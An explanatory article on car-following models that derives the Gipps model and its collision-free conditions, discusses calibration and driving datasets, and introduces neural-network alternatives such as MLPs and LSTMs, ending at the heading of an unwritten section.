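# Learned car-following models and the Gipps model: accuracy on real vehicle pairs and failures in complex cases

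## What does a car-following model predict, and what data is it tested on?

A car-following model is a formula or computer program that predicts how a vehicle adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead of it in the same lane. Engineers have written such models since the 1950s, and traffic simulation still depends on them. For most of that time the models were short formulas. One of the best known, published by P. G. Gipps in 1981, sets a car's next speed by a rule about being able to stop safely. Over roughly the past decade, neural networks trained on recordings of real driving have become the main rival to these formulas, and the papers that introduce them usually report that they predict real drivers more accurately. How credible those reports are depends on what the model had to predict and which drivers it was tested on.

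An automated car has to choose its speed behind another vehicle and anticipate how the human drivers around it will speed up and brake. Car-following models are used for both. In *Car-Following Models*, a review of the field, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) find that adaptive cruise control (ACC), the system in production cars that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, already uses the models' basic principles.

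### One pair on a road

When one car follows another in the same lane, the car ahead is the leader, the car behind is the follower, and together they make a pair. Suppose the leader travels at 13 m/s (47 km/h) and the follower at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The gap is the distance from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper. If their front bumpers are 25 m apart and the leader is 5 m long, the gap is 20 m. The speed difference, follower minus leader, is 2 m/s, so the follower is closing in. If the follower then slows from 15.0 to 14.9 m/s in a tenth of a second, its acceleration is −1 m/s².

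(The vocabulary is less settled than this suggests. Some papers call the gap "spacing" or "headway", and some subtract the follower's speed from the leader's, which flips the sign of the speed difference.)

A recording typically repeats these readings ten times a second, so a minute of driving gives 600 rows. The follower's speed plotted against time is its speed profile. A car-following model takes the leader's motion as given and does not predict steering or lane changes. Its inputs are the two speeds and the gap, and its output is the follower's next speed in some models and its acceleration in others. If the output is an acceleration, the new speed is the old speed plus the acceleration times the length of the time step. Repeating this along the whole recording gives a predicted speed profile to compare with the real one.

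The usual measure of the mismatch is the root mean square error (RMSE). With e₁ to e_N standing for the differences between prediction and observation at N moments,

RMSE = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N).

If a model predicts three speeds exactly and misses the fourth by 2 m/s, the squared errors add up to 4, their mean is 1, and the RMSE is 1 m/s. This is higher than the average miss of 0.5 m/s because squaring makes large misses count for more. Some papers leave out the root. *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from five public driving datasets, reports the mean square error of the gap, so a score of 16 there corresponds to an RMSE of 4 m.

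RMSE measures how closely a model's driving matches a real driver's. The common measure of danger is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until impact if neither car changes speed. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, so in the example above it is 20 m divided by 2 m/s, or 10 seconds. TTC misses the danger of following too closely at the same speed. Two cars 2 m apart, both doing 30 m/s, have no finite TTC because the gap is not shrinking.

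### Fitting a model and running it

Car-following models are either classical or learned. A classical model is a formula with a few parameters, each of which describes something about the driver or the car. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which dates from 2000 and is the other common baseline besides Gipps, has five parameters: a desired speed, a minimum gap, a desired time headway (roughly, how many seconds the driver likes to stay behind the leader), an acceleration and a braking rate. A learned model is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, that have no meaning individually. *Towards Robust Car Following Dynamics Modeling via Blackbox Models* (Shahid and Fleming, 2024) compared both types on the same recordings, using a network whose layer sizes imply about 13,000 weights. It also points out that classical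 models need data too, so the difference between the two types is one of degree.

Calibration means choosing a formula's parameters so that it fits recorded driving. Suppose a driver keeps a gap equal to a fixed distance plus the distance travelled in a fixed time, and the recording shows steady gaps of 17 m at 10 m/s and 32 m at 20 m/s. A fixed distance of 2 m and a time of 1.5 s then reproduce both gaps exactly. Real recordings never fit exactly, so a search program tries many combinations of parameters and keeps the one with the smallest error. Shahid and Fleming used a genetic algorithm, which creates new combinations from the best earlier ones.

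Training does the same job for a network's weights. Suppose a toy network has one weight, 0.5, and predicts the follower's acceleration by multiplying that weight by the speed difference (the leader's speed minus the follower's). When the difference is −2 m/s, it predicts −1 m/s², but the recorded acceleration was −1.4 m/s². The training program works out whether raising or lowering the weight would reduce the squared error, then takes a small step in that direction. With a step factor of 0.01, the weight becomes 0.516 and the prediction becomes −1.03 m/s², slightly closer to the recorded value. A real training run makes many such corrections, each adjusting all the weights at once. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) points out that, in machine learning terms, calibration and training are both regression.

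In both cases, a fair test needs driving data that was not used for fitting. Shahid and Fleming used 80% of each time series for fitting and 20% for testing, for both the formulas and the learned models.

Fitting a model also requires choosing which error to minimize, because a small speed error can add up to a large gap error. For example, a model that runs 0.1 m/s too fast for a minute has a speed RMSE of only 0.1 m/s, but its gap is 6 m too short by the end of that minute.

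A test can run the model in one-step prediction or in closed-loop simulation. In one-step prediction, the model receives the true speeds and gap at every recorded moment and predicts only the next moment. The recorded state then replaces the prediction, so errors do not carry over. The step can be longer than the recording interval. For example, Adewale, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Neural Network for Predicting Car-following Behaviour*, predict the follower's speed one second ahead. In closed-loop simulation, only the follower's starting state comes from the recording. After that, the model uses its own predicted speed and the gap that results from it, while the leader still moves as recorded.

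The difference is large. If a model adds 0.01 m/s too much at every 0.1-second step, its one-step prediction error stays at 0.01 m/s, which is too small to notice. In closed loop, if nothing corrects the model, the simulated follower is 1 m/s too fast after ten seconds and about 5 m too close to the leader. A good model corrects itself by braking as the gap shrinks, while a bad one drifts away or runs into the leader. Simulators and automated cars need models that stay accurate in closed loop, because neither has a record of what the follower does next.

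### Cars with instruments on board

Some of the recordings come from experiments in which researchers put satellite receivers on a line of cars, called a platoon, and sent it down a road. Every car except the first is the follower in one pair.

The oldest of the three platoons drove around Naples in October 2002 and February 2003. Punzo, Formisano and Torrieri (2005) recorded four cars for about 24 minutes in total, on congested urban roads and on a rural bypass. A researcher drove the lead car, and university students who knew the route but not the purpose of the experiment drove the others. The receivers recorded each car's position ten times a second with a nominal accuracy of about 1 cm, but reflections from buildings made some readings in town less accurate.

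Small position errors can cause large speed errors, because speed is computed from the difference between successive positions. If one reading is 5 cm too far back and the next, a tenth of a second later, is 5 cm too far forward, the computed speed is wrong by 1 m/s, and the computed acceleration can be very inaccurate. Errors also accumulate when speeds are added up over time to get distance. Punzo and colleagues calculate that measurement errors of 10 cm with the same sign, repeated for two seconds, add up to 2 m of travelled distance. If two cars are standing 1 m apart in a queue, that error puts the follower's computed position inside the leader. They corrected for this by estimating the speeds of all four cars jointly, so that the speeds, added up over time, reproduce the measured gaps.

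The Hefei experiment, which later papers label JIANG, was much bigger. On 19 January 2013 Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, sent 25 human-driven cars down a 3.2 km suburban road in China with no traffic lights. The first driver held speeds that the researchers had set in advance, and the others drove normally but did not overtake. Receivers recorded each car's position to within 1 m and its speed to within 1 km/h, every 0.1 seconds. A gap computed from two such positions could therefore be wrong by up to 2 m, which is a large error when the cars are moving very slowly.

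*On some experimental features of car-following behavior and how to model them* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2015) describes a Hefei driver who held a nearly constant 25 km/h, close to the leader's speed, while the gap grew from around 15 m to more than 30 m. The same car also stayed 30 to 60 m behind its leader at about 51 km/h and then less than 25 m behind at about 56 km/h. Drivers may not bother to correct a gap while the speeds match, or the gap they prefer may change over time; the researchers consider both explanations. In either case, a formula that assigns one steady gap to each speed cannot reproduce this behavior, and some of any model's error on this data probably comes from human irregularity that the speeds and the gap do not reveal.

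The AstaZero platoon, named after a Swedish test track, has the most precise measurements of the three. It is part of OpenACC, a public database that Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (*openACC*, 2020) set up to study commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC). Five high-end cars drove laps of a 5.7 km circuit over two days in 2019. The leader, an Audi A8, always ran on ACC, and its driver created disturbances by briefly lowering the set speed. The followers ran on ACC in some tests and under human control in others. The positioning system was precise to 2 cm in position and 2 cm/s in speed, and the researchers reduced its roughly 100 readings per second to ten.

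Shahid and Fleming, who used all three platoons, describe the AstaZero data as coming from automated vehicles, which is true in a limited sense. ACC controls speed and distance under a driver's constant supervision, so these vehicles are much less automated than a car that drives itself through a city.

### Traffic seen from outside

Cameras capture far more drivers than any platoon experiment, and these drivers are not taking part in a study, but each vehicle stays in view only briefly.

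The best-known camera data comes from the US government's Next Generation Simulation programme (NGSIM). According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras on top of a 30-story building filmed about 500 m of a California freeway on 13 April 2005, for 45 minutes in all, as the afternoon congestion built up. Software extracted each vehicle's position from the video every 0.1 seconds. A second freeway site, in Los Angeles, covers 640 m.

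The NGSIM data has well-known errors. Researchers have published a repaired version of the first 15 minutes, and *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016), which uses its 3,366 vehicle trajectories, assumes that the repair removed the noise and inconsistencies. But *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) concludes that the errors are "beyond anything that could be corrected" by cleaning or interpolating the published numbers. If this is right, smoothing makes the data look more plausible without making it accurate. In separate work, Coifman extracted the trajectories again by hand, found scale errors in the original conversion from image to road position, and obtained 23% more vehicles, each tracked over a 14% longer distance. A model's low error on the original NGSIM data may partly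 result from learning errors that the video software introduced.

The German highD dataset is cleaner. Chen and colleagues report that a drone with a high-resolution camera hovered beside highways around Cologne and filmed ordinary traffic at 25 frames per second, with a stated position error under 10 cm. But the filmed stretch is short, at around 420 m according to Makridis and colleagues. That is shorter than either NGSIM freeway site, although *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) describes highD as covering longer distances. *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, which uses highD, recommends more than 50 seconds of following to calibrate the IDM reliably. A car takes that long to cover 420 m only if it averages less than about 30 km/h, so on a highway only congested traffic meets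 the requirement.

These camera recordings contain no self-driving cars, so for those the comparisons use data from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. Its test vehicles record their surroundings with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Adewale and colleagues use vehicle pairs that another group extracted from this data, with readings every 0.1 seconds. They label each pair with the follower first, using HDV for a human-driven vehicle and AV for an automated one. There are 1,032 HDV-HDV pairs, 274 HDV-AV pairs (a human behind a Waymo car) and 196 AV-HDV pairs (a Waymo car behind a human), but no pairs in which one automated car follows another.

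Neither Adewale and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a measurement error for the Waymo data. The driving is mostly slow and urban. In AV-HDV pairs with a gap of 10 m or less, the follower's mean speed is 0.1 m/s, so these are mostly cars standing in a queue. Each Waymo scene lasts 20 seconds, so the 196 AV-HDV pairs together contain at most about 65 minutes of automated following.

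## How does the Gipps model work, and what does it guarantee?

Most car-following formulas of the 1960s and 1970s computed a driver's acceleration from the speed difference and the distance to the leader, each raised to some power. Gipps (1981), in *A behavioural car-following model for computer simulation*, objected that their constants have no obvious connection to recognizable traits of a driver or a car. A simulation also had to evaluate the formulas several times per reaction time and store past speeds and positions. Gipps's model needs one calculation per reaction time, and its parameters are mostly things one could ask a driver about, such as how fast they like to go and how hard they are willing to brake.

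### Two speeds, of which the lower applies

At each step the model computes two candidates for the follower's speed one reaction time later. The free speed is what the driver would reach on an empty road. The safe speed is the highest speed from which the follower could still stop behind the leader if the leader suddenly braked to a halt. The follower's new speed is the lower of the two.

With v for the follower's current speed, V for its desired speed, a for its maximum acceleration and τ for the reaction time, the free speed is

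v_free = v + 2.5 a τ (1 − v/V) √(0.025 + v/V).

The factor (1 − v/V) shrinks to zero as the car approaches its desired speed, and the square root keeps acceleration low when the car is barely moving. Acceleration therefore starts at about 0.4a from standstill, peaks at almost exactly a at about a third of the desired speed, and then falls toward zero. The constants 2.5 and 0.025 are empirical. Gipps plotted the speeds and accelerations of an instrumented car on an arterial road, drew a curve around the points, and chose this form because it was the easiest to compute of several that fitted equally well.

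The safe speed depends on the follower's braking rate, the follower's estimate of the leader's braking rate, and the gap between the two vehicles. Gipps wrote braking rates as negative accelerations, but here they are positive numbers to make the formulas easier to read.

| Symbol | Meaning | Gipps's value in 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| V | desired speed | mean 20 m/s, standard deviation 3.2 m/s |
| a | maximum acceleration the driver wishes to use | mean 1.7 m/s², standard deviation 0.3 m/s² |
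| B | hardest braking the driver wishes to use | 2a, so 3.4 m/s² on average |
| B̂ | the driver's estimate of the leader's hardest braking | the larger of 3.0 and (B + 3.0)/2, in m/s² |
| τ | reaction time, and also the time step | 2/3 s for every driver |
| θ | extra delay the driver allows for | τ/2, so 1/3 s |
| s | effective length of a vehicle: its body plus a margin that the car behind keeps even at standstill | mean 6.5 m, standard deviation 0.3 m |

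Gipps used these values to simulate three lanes of a divided highway, drawing V, a and s at random for each vehicle. The simulated traffic showed the horseshoe-shaped relation between speed and flow that engineers observe on real roads. The 1981 paper validated the model only by this match. Unlike the later comparisons with neural networks, it did not test the model against the recorded speeds of any individual follower.

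### Deriving the safe speed

Suppose the leader, travelling at v_L, starts to brake right now. Let g be the gap minus the standstill margin, and let w be the follower's speed one reaction time from now, which is the unknown. Four distances matter:

- The leader brakes at B̂ and stops after v_L²/(2B̂).
- The follower has not reacted yet. During τ its speed changes evenly from v to w, so it covers (v + w)τ/2.
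- Gipps then allows for a further delay θ at speed w, which adds wθ.
- Finally the follower brakes at B and needs another w²/(2B) to stop.

The follower stops in time if its total distance is no more than g plus the leader's stopping distance. With θ = τ/2, this means

(v + w)τ/2 + wτ/2 + w²/(2B) ≤ g + v_L²/(2B̂).

Multiplying by 2B and collecting the terms in w gives

w² + 2Bτw ≤ B(2g − vτ + v_L²/B̂).

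This is an ordinary quadratic, and the largest w that satisfies it is the safe speed:

v_safe = −Bτ + √(B²τ² + B(2g − vτ + v_L²/B̂)).

The extra delay θ gives the driver a margin for error and also changes how the car brakes. Gipps points out that without it, a car approaching a stop line would hold its desired speed until the last possible moment and then brake as hard as its driver is willing to. With the delay, the car starts braking earlier, gradually eases off the brake and crawls up to the line.

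### A worked case

In this example, a follower travels at 15 m/s behind a leader at 12 m/s, with 20 m between them after subtracting the standstill margin. The parameters are τ = 1 s, B = B̂ = 3 m/s², a = 1.7 m/s² and V = 20 m/s.

The free speed is 15 + 2.5 × 1.7 × 1 × 0.25 × √0.775, or about 15.9 m/s. For the safe speed, the bracket is 40 − 15 + 48 = 73, so

v_safe = −3 + √(9 + 3 × 73) = −3 + √228 ≈ 12.1 m/s.

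The lower speed applies, so the follower slows from 15 to 12.1 m/s within one second. The stopping distances confirm the result. The follower would cover 13.5 m while reacting, 6.1 m during the extra delay and 24.4 m while braking, a total of 44 m. The leader is 20 m ahead and would need 24 m to stop, which also adds up to 44 m.

The follower brakes hard, just under the 3 m/s² limit, because it starts too close for its speed in this example. If the same follower starts 40 m back, its speeds over the next four seconds are 15.7, 15.1, 14.5 and 14.1 m/s. It speeds up briefly, then slows by about half a metre per second each second.

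Where does the follower settle if the leader holds its speed? Setting all the speeds in the stopping condition to the same v gives the steady gap:

g = 1.5τv + (v²/2)(1/B − 1/B̂).

If the two braking rates are equal, the second term is zero and the gap is 1.5τv plus the standstill margin. At 12 m/s, 1.5τv is 18 m. The 1.5τ is the reaction time τ plus the extra τ/2. If the follower expects the leader to brake harder than the follower would (B̂ > B), it keeps a longer gap.

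### When the rule prevents a collision

An appendix to Gipps's paper contains a proof, though what it establishes is narrower than "the model never crashes". It shows that if the stopping condition holds at one step, then braking at B is enough to make it hold at the next step too, so the follower never runs out of permitted speeds. For this to rule out a rear-end collision, five things have to be true:

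1. The follower starts at a safe speed and distance, meaning that the stopping condition already holds.
2. The leader never brakes harder than B̂.
3. The extra delay θ is τ/2. (The algebra also works for a longer delay. With a shorter one, the follower may have to brake harder than B in the step in which it comes to rest.)
4. The follower knows the gap and both speeds exactly, recalculates every τ, and reaches the computed speed on time.
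5. The follower's B is no larger than B̂.

Gipps did not state the last condition, but *Resolving Collisions for the Gipps Car-Following Model* (Lücken, 2019) explains why it is necessary. The stopping condition compares only the places where the two cars come to rest. If the follower can brake much harder than the leader, its calculated stopping point can be behind the leader even though the cars would collide before stopping. In Lücken's example, both cars travel at 10 m/s, the leader brakes at 1.5 m/s², and the follower can brake at 4.5 m/s². The follower hits the leader even though it estimates the leader's braking correctly. With these numbers, the steady-gap formula gives about −12 m, which would put the follower's front bumper inside the leader.

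Wilson (2001), who studied the model's steady states mathematically in *An analysis of Gipps's car-following model of highway traffic*, considered a B above B̂ unphysical and thought users should avoid it. Lücken replies that some drivers do follow closely because they are ready to brake hard, and that a maximum safe speed should exist for them too. The simplest repair replaces B̂ with B in the formula whenever B is larger, which prevents the crash but also stops these drivers from following more closely. Lücken's repair instead requires the gap to stay positive throughout the imagined braking, which permits shorter gaps that are still safe.

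Gipps's own parameter values break two of the conditions. An average driver in the 1981 simulation has a B of 3.4 m/s² and, by the rule in the table, assumes that the leader brakes at 3.2 m/s², so B is larger than B̂. Since leaders in the same simulation are willing to brake at 3.4 m/s² on average, about 63% of them can brake harder than this driver assumes. The discrepancies are small and would probably cause a crash only after an unusual sequence of events, but the proof does not cover that simulation.

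### How the conditions break on a real road

**The leader brakes harder than assumed.** If the leader in the worked case brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 3, it stops in 12 m, which leaves the follower 32 m in all. The follower uses 13.5 m while slowing to 12.1 m/s. If it then brakes at 3 m/s², it overshoots the available distance by about 6 m, even without the extra delay. It would need to brake at about 4 m/s² to stop in time.

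Gipps answered that B describes how hard a driver *wishes* to brake, and that the car can brake harder if necessary. That is reasonable, because drivers normally leave much of their braking capacity unused. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) puts comfortable braking at about 1.67 m/s² and emergency braking on a dry road at about 9 m/s². But the protection then comes from spare braking capacity that is not in the formula.

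**Another car cuts in.** This breaks the requirement of a safe starting point, since the new leader may appear closer than the follower would ever have chosen. If a car doing 12 m/s moves in and leaves a gap of 5 m instead of 20 m, the safe speed drops to 8.7 m/s and the follower must brake at 6.3 m/s². *Physics-augmented models to simulate commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) systems* (He, Montanino and colleagues, 2021) notes that neither the IDM nor the Gipps model limits how hard a car can brake, so both can produce unrealistically hard braking after a cut-in.

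If the object that appears 5 m ahead is stationary, the formula has no answer at all, because the number under the square root is negative. Lücken points out that the original model has no rule for a car that must stop within a single time step, and that a programmer has to add one. (No rule would avoid the collision in this example. Stopping from 15 m/s in 5 m takes 22.5 m/s², more than twice Jin's figure for an emergency stop.)

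**The driver reacts late.** Two cars at 12 m/s with the steady gap of 18 m have exactly enough room if the follower starts to brake 1.5 s after the leader does. If it starts 2 s after, it needs 6 m more. The standstill margin covers some of that, but typical margins are only 2 m in the city and 3 m on highways (Treiber and Kesting, 2013, *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*), so the cars collide.

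Changing how a program runs the formula can also invalidate the guarantee. Gipps's proof assumes one update per reaction time τ. Many later implementations, including the one that Shahid and Fleming tested, divide the planned speed change by τ to get an acceleration and then recalculate every 0.1 s, so the follower completes only a fraction of each planned change before the next update. This may well be harmless, but Gipps's proof doesn't cover it. Jin warns in a similar context that some common ways of updating positions and speeds can cause a collision with a stopped leader even when no collision has occurred at any earlier step.

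### Fitting the parameters

Gipps hoped that users could set most of the model's parameters without elaborate calibration. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues (2014) tested something close to this idea in *Calibration of the Gipps Car-following Model Using Trajectory Data*. They equipped a car with satellite positioning, accelerometers and a lidar rangefinder that measured the distance to the vehicle ahead or behind. They then estimated each parameter separately from its physical meaning, and also used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination of parameters that minimized the difference between simulated and real gaps.

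Parameters fitted with a genetic algorithm reproduced the recorded situation very accurately but transferred poorly to others. The Gipps model can therefore overfit, a danger people usually associate with neural networks, even though it has about seven parameters. Parameters estimated separately gave a satisfactory fit across a wide range of traffic conditions, and the researchers recommend them for forecasting.

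A search probably finds values that work in one recording and not in the next because different combinations of parameters produce almost the same driving. In the worked case, the safe speed is 12.06 m/s if B and B̂ are both 1.67 m/s², and 12.21 m/s if both are 9 m/s². It is therefore hard to tell from a recording of calm following whether a driver is gentle or willing to brake with full force. Changing the *ratio* of the two rates has a larger effect. Keeping B at 3 m/s² and raising B̂ to 6 m/s² lowers the safe speed to 9.5 m/s. Gipps saw the same pattern in simulated traffic, where the curve relating speed to flow responded strongly to V, τ and B̂ but hardly at all to a, B or s.

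The other parameters have similar problems:

- The steady gap depends only on the sum of τ and θ, so steady following cannot separate them.
- V and a affect only the free speed. If the follower spends the whole recording stuck behind its leader, the data contain almost no information about either.
- A longer reaction time and a more pessimistic estimate of the leader's braking both lengthen the gap, so one can stand in for the other.

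*Hybrid Calibration of Microscopic Simulation Models* (Vasconcelos, Seco and Bastos Silva, 2014) fits the model to traffic counts and average speeds instead of individual trajectories. The method is simple when B equals B̂. The analyst takes the desired speed from nearly empty roads and the effective length from how densely cars pack in a jam, then adjusts τ until the curve matches. For a Portuguese freeway, the paper shows one curve with τ = 1.0 s and B and B̂ both 3 m/s², and another with τ = 0.6 s and B̂ = 3.6 m/s². At 20 m/s these imply steady gaps of 30 m and 29 m, even though the reaction times differ by 0.4 s. At 10 m/s the gaps are 15 m and 12 m, so an analyst can distinguish the two settings with data from a wide range of speeds.

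The choice of search method and error measure also adds uncertainty. Punzo, Ciuffo and Montanino (2012) checked the combinations used in earlier research in *Can results of car-following model calibration based on trajectory data be trusted?* and found that some have limits for this model. Most users also leave the constants in the free-speed formula at Gipps's values. In *Thirty years of the Gipps' car-following model*, Ciuffo, Punzo and Montanino (2012) compared several versions of the model on real trajectories and concluded that these constants need calibration too. Calibrating them should improve the predictions, but it means estimating even more parameters from the data.

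Calibration can also undo the safety guarantee. Shahid and Fleming treat θ as a free parameter, as do He and colleagues. If nothing restricts the search, it can choose a θ below τ/2 or a B above B̂ because the error happens to be smaller there, and the fitted model is then no longer one that Gipps's proof covers. He and colleagues fitted ninety model variants to cars driving on ACC. The Gipps-based ones matched the calibration recordings best, but when the researchers used the fitted parameters to simulate different recordings, the IDM-based ones were by far the most robust and produced almost no crashes. (Many of these variants also included a perception delay or a lag in the car's response, either of which violates the assumption that the follower reaches the computed speed on time.)

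### What the formula leaves out

Treiber and Kesting describe a simplified version of the model, whose driving they call "excessively 'robotic'", with abrupt transitions. In this version, the car can only accelerate fully, hold its speed or brake fully. The original model is smoother because its free acceleration fades near the desired speed and θ softens the braking. Gipps also argued that the change from free driving to following is normally smooth, because the safe speed starts to limit the car's speed well before the car needs maximum braking.

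The follower's motion is not entirely smooth, however. In the 40 m version of the worked case, the follower accelerates at 0.65 m/s² for one second and brakes at 0.60 m/s² in the next. A human driver who could see the slower car ahead would probably have eased off the accelerator sooner.

Treiber and Kesting also criticize the model's braking rate, B. In their simplified version, if B is the hardest the car can brake, the car brakes that hard at every routine stop. If B is a comfortable rate, the car can crash when its leader brakes harder. Gipps's separate B̂ helps with this, but the formula still uses the same B in every situation. The IDM instead lets braking rise above the comfortable rate in a critical situation and return to it afterwards.

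Gipps's paper also fixes the reaction time τ at one value for every driver at every moment. The same τ is the simulation's time step and the main determinant of the following gap, so a modeller who wants a driver to react quickly but keep a long distance has to get that distance from θ or B̂. The model can't represent a driver who is attentive now and looking at a phone ten seconds later. The simulated driver also reads the gap and the leader's speed exactly and responds identically every time. A formula like this can't reproduce the behaviour of the Hefei driver whose gap doubled at a nearly constant speed.

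With some parameters, the model can also reproduce unstable traffic, in which a small disturbance grows into a stop-and-go wave. Gipps simulated seven identical cars with B = 3 m/s² and briefly disturbed the speed of the first. The disturbance shrank from car to car when B̂ was 3.5 m/s², a property that engineers call string stability, but grew when B̂ was 2.5 m/s². A possible reason is the gap between cars, which by the steady-gap formula is about 20 m at 15 m/s in the first case and only 7.5 m in the second. Wilson's mathematical analysis also found both stable and unstable regimes. *Steady-State Solutions and Multiclass Calibration of Gipps Microscopic Traffic Flow Model* (Punzo and Tripodi, 2007) traces some researchers' belief that the model cannot produce instability to particular combinations of parameters. Anyone simulating traffic jams faces a trade-off, because Gipps's growing waves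 appeared with B above B̂, which is exactly where the collision guarantee fails.

### The Krauss model and the simulators

Stefan Krauss's model of the late 1990s addresses the driver who never errs. It belongs to the same family, because it also derives a safe speed from braking distances, but its formula is different:

v_safe = v_L + (g − v_Lτ) / (τ + (v + v_L)/(2B)).

In the Krauss model, the follower aims for the lowest of the safe speed, its desired speed and the speed it can reach by accelerating. The model then subtracts a random amount at every step, so the simulated driver sometimes dawdles for no reason. Treiber and Kesting describe the model as essentially a stochastic version of the Gipps model. In the worked case, the Krauss safe speed is about 13.5 m/s before the random reduction, compared with 12.1 m/s for Gipps. The Krauss formula has no extra delay of τ/2, so its steady gap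 is τv instead of 1.5τv.

Both models are in everyday use. Gipps's model is the core of the commercial simulator Aimsun. According to Vasconcelos, Seco and Bastos Silva, Aimsun fixes θ at τ/2 and users cannot change it. SISTM, the highway simulator of the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, also uses Gipps's model. The open-source simulator SUMO uses a variant of the Krauss model by default.

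## How do neural networks learn to follow a car?

A car-following neural network has no built-in braking distance, reaction time or desired speed. With enough weights, it can approximate almost any relation between its inputs and its output, and the recorded driving it is trained on determines which one it learns. Designs differ mainly in how much past driving they take as input and how far ahead they predict.

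### From three readings to a speed

The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. For a whole layer this is

h = g(Wx + b),

where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights, b the constants and g the nonlinear function. A common choice for g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without g, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

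Take again the follower at 15 m/s that is 20 m behind a leader at 13 m/s. A toy network with two units could work like this:

- Unit 1 computes 2 − 0.1 × gap + 0.5 × speed difference, which is 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.
- Unit 2 adds the leader's speed and the speed difference, which gives the follower's current speed, 15 m/s.
- The output is unit 2 minus 0.8 × unit 1, or 14.2 m/s.

If the gap is 40 m instead, unit 1 comes to −1, ReLU turns this into 0, and the predicted speed stays at 15 m/s. The toy follower therefore slows down when it is close and closing in, and otherwise holds its speed. (These weights are easy to read because they are made up. In a trained network, a single unit rarely has such a tidy job.)

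The MLP that Adewale and colleagues trained on Waymo data takes the same three inputs and predicts the follower's speed one second later. It has two hidden layers of 60 units each, which implies about 4,000 weights. Its output unit applies a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, so the speeds must have been scaled to that range. The network therefore can't predict a speed above the top of the scale.

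### A memory with three gates

An MLP gives the same output for the same three readings, whatever happened before. A recurrent network works through a recording step by step and carries some numbers from each step to the next. The kind that car-following researchers use most often is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997. It keeps two sets of numbers. *Deep Learning Algorithms for Longitudinal Driving Behavior Prediction* (Lucente, Maarssoe and colleagues, 2024) describes the cell state c as its long-term memory and the hidden state h, the output of the latest step, as its short-term memory.

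Three gates control what happens to them. Each gate is a small layer with a sigmoid (σ) at the end, so it produces numbers between 0 (block everything) and 1 (let everything through). With x_t for the current readings and h_(t−1) for the previous hidden state, the gates are:

- the forget gate, f_t = σ(W_f[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_f), which sets how much of the old cell state survives;
- the input gate, i_t = σ(W_i[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_i), which sets how much new information enters;
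- the output gate, o_t = σ(W_o[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_o), which sets how much of the cell state goes into the output.

A fourth layer proposes the new content, c̃_t = tanh(W_c[h_(t−1), x_t] + b_c), where tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. The cell and the output then follow, with the products taken number by number:

c_t = f_t × c_(t−1) + i_t × c̃_t

h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

A last ordinary layer turns h_t into a predicted speed or acceleration.

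Suppose one number in the cell records that the leader has braked, and it starts at 0. When the leader brakes, the input gate opens to 0.9 and the proposed content is 0.9, so the cell rises to 0.81. The leader then holds its speed and the input gate closes. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, the cell still holds 0.73 after ten steps, which is one second of a typical recording. If the forget gate stays at 0.8, only 0.09 is left. Training adjusts the gates' weights along with all the others, so nobody has to specify what the cell should store or for how long.

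The four layers give an LSTM many weights. The LSTM that Adewale and colleagues trained has hidden layers of 475 and 61 units. If both are LSTM layers, it has roughly a million weights, about 260 times as many as their MLP.

### What the past adds

Most obviously, memory lets a network account for reaction delay. For example, two recordings might show the same present state, with both cars doing 13 m/s and a gap of 20 m. In the first, the cars have driven like that for ten seconds. In the second, the leader was doing 15 m/s a second ago and has just braked, while the follower was speeding up to catch it. A driver who reacts a second late will keep speeding up for a moment in the second case but not in the first. An MLP that receives only the present readings has to predict the same speed for both, so at best it predicts an average. The Gipps model includes a reaction time, but it also predicts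 the same speed for both because its formula uses only the present state.

Recent braking can affect a driver for longer than the driver's reaction time. At the same speed, drivers often keep a different gap when slowing down than when speeding up again, which traffic researchers call hysteresis. In *Long memory is important*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) gave deep-learning models histories of different lengths and found that only the models given long histories reproduced hysteresis correctly.

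A few seconds of history may also be enough to reveal a driver's style, such as whether they brake early and gently or late and hard. In principle, an LSTM can then model different drivers with a single set of weights, whereas the Gipps model needs separate parameters for each.

It is less clear how many seconds of history are useful. Lucente and colleagues found little difference between windows of one, two and three seconds, and concluded that one second contains most of the necessary information. But they predicted each vehicle's motion from its own past alone, without a leader, and they measured the final position error. Hysteresis might contribute little to the average of that error but still matter a great deal in simulations of traffic jams.

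Networks without gates can also use the past. A plain feed-forward network (MLP) can receive the last few readings as extra inputs, and a convolutional network (CNN) slides a small set of weights along the recording to detect short patterns. Lucente and colleagues trained each of their designs 25 times on Waymo data, with three seconds of history and a prediction six seconds ahead. The average final position error was about 3.4 m for the MLPs and 3.3 m for the best LSTMs and CNNs, which were statistically indistinguishable from each other. Because the MLPs had the same history, the small difference comes from how the networks process it. On the larger NGSIM freeway data, the LSTM designs were more accurate than the others.

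### The Rome experiment

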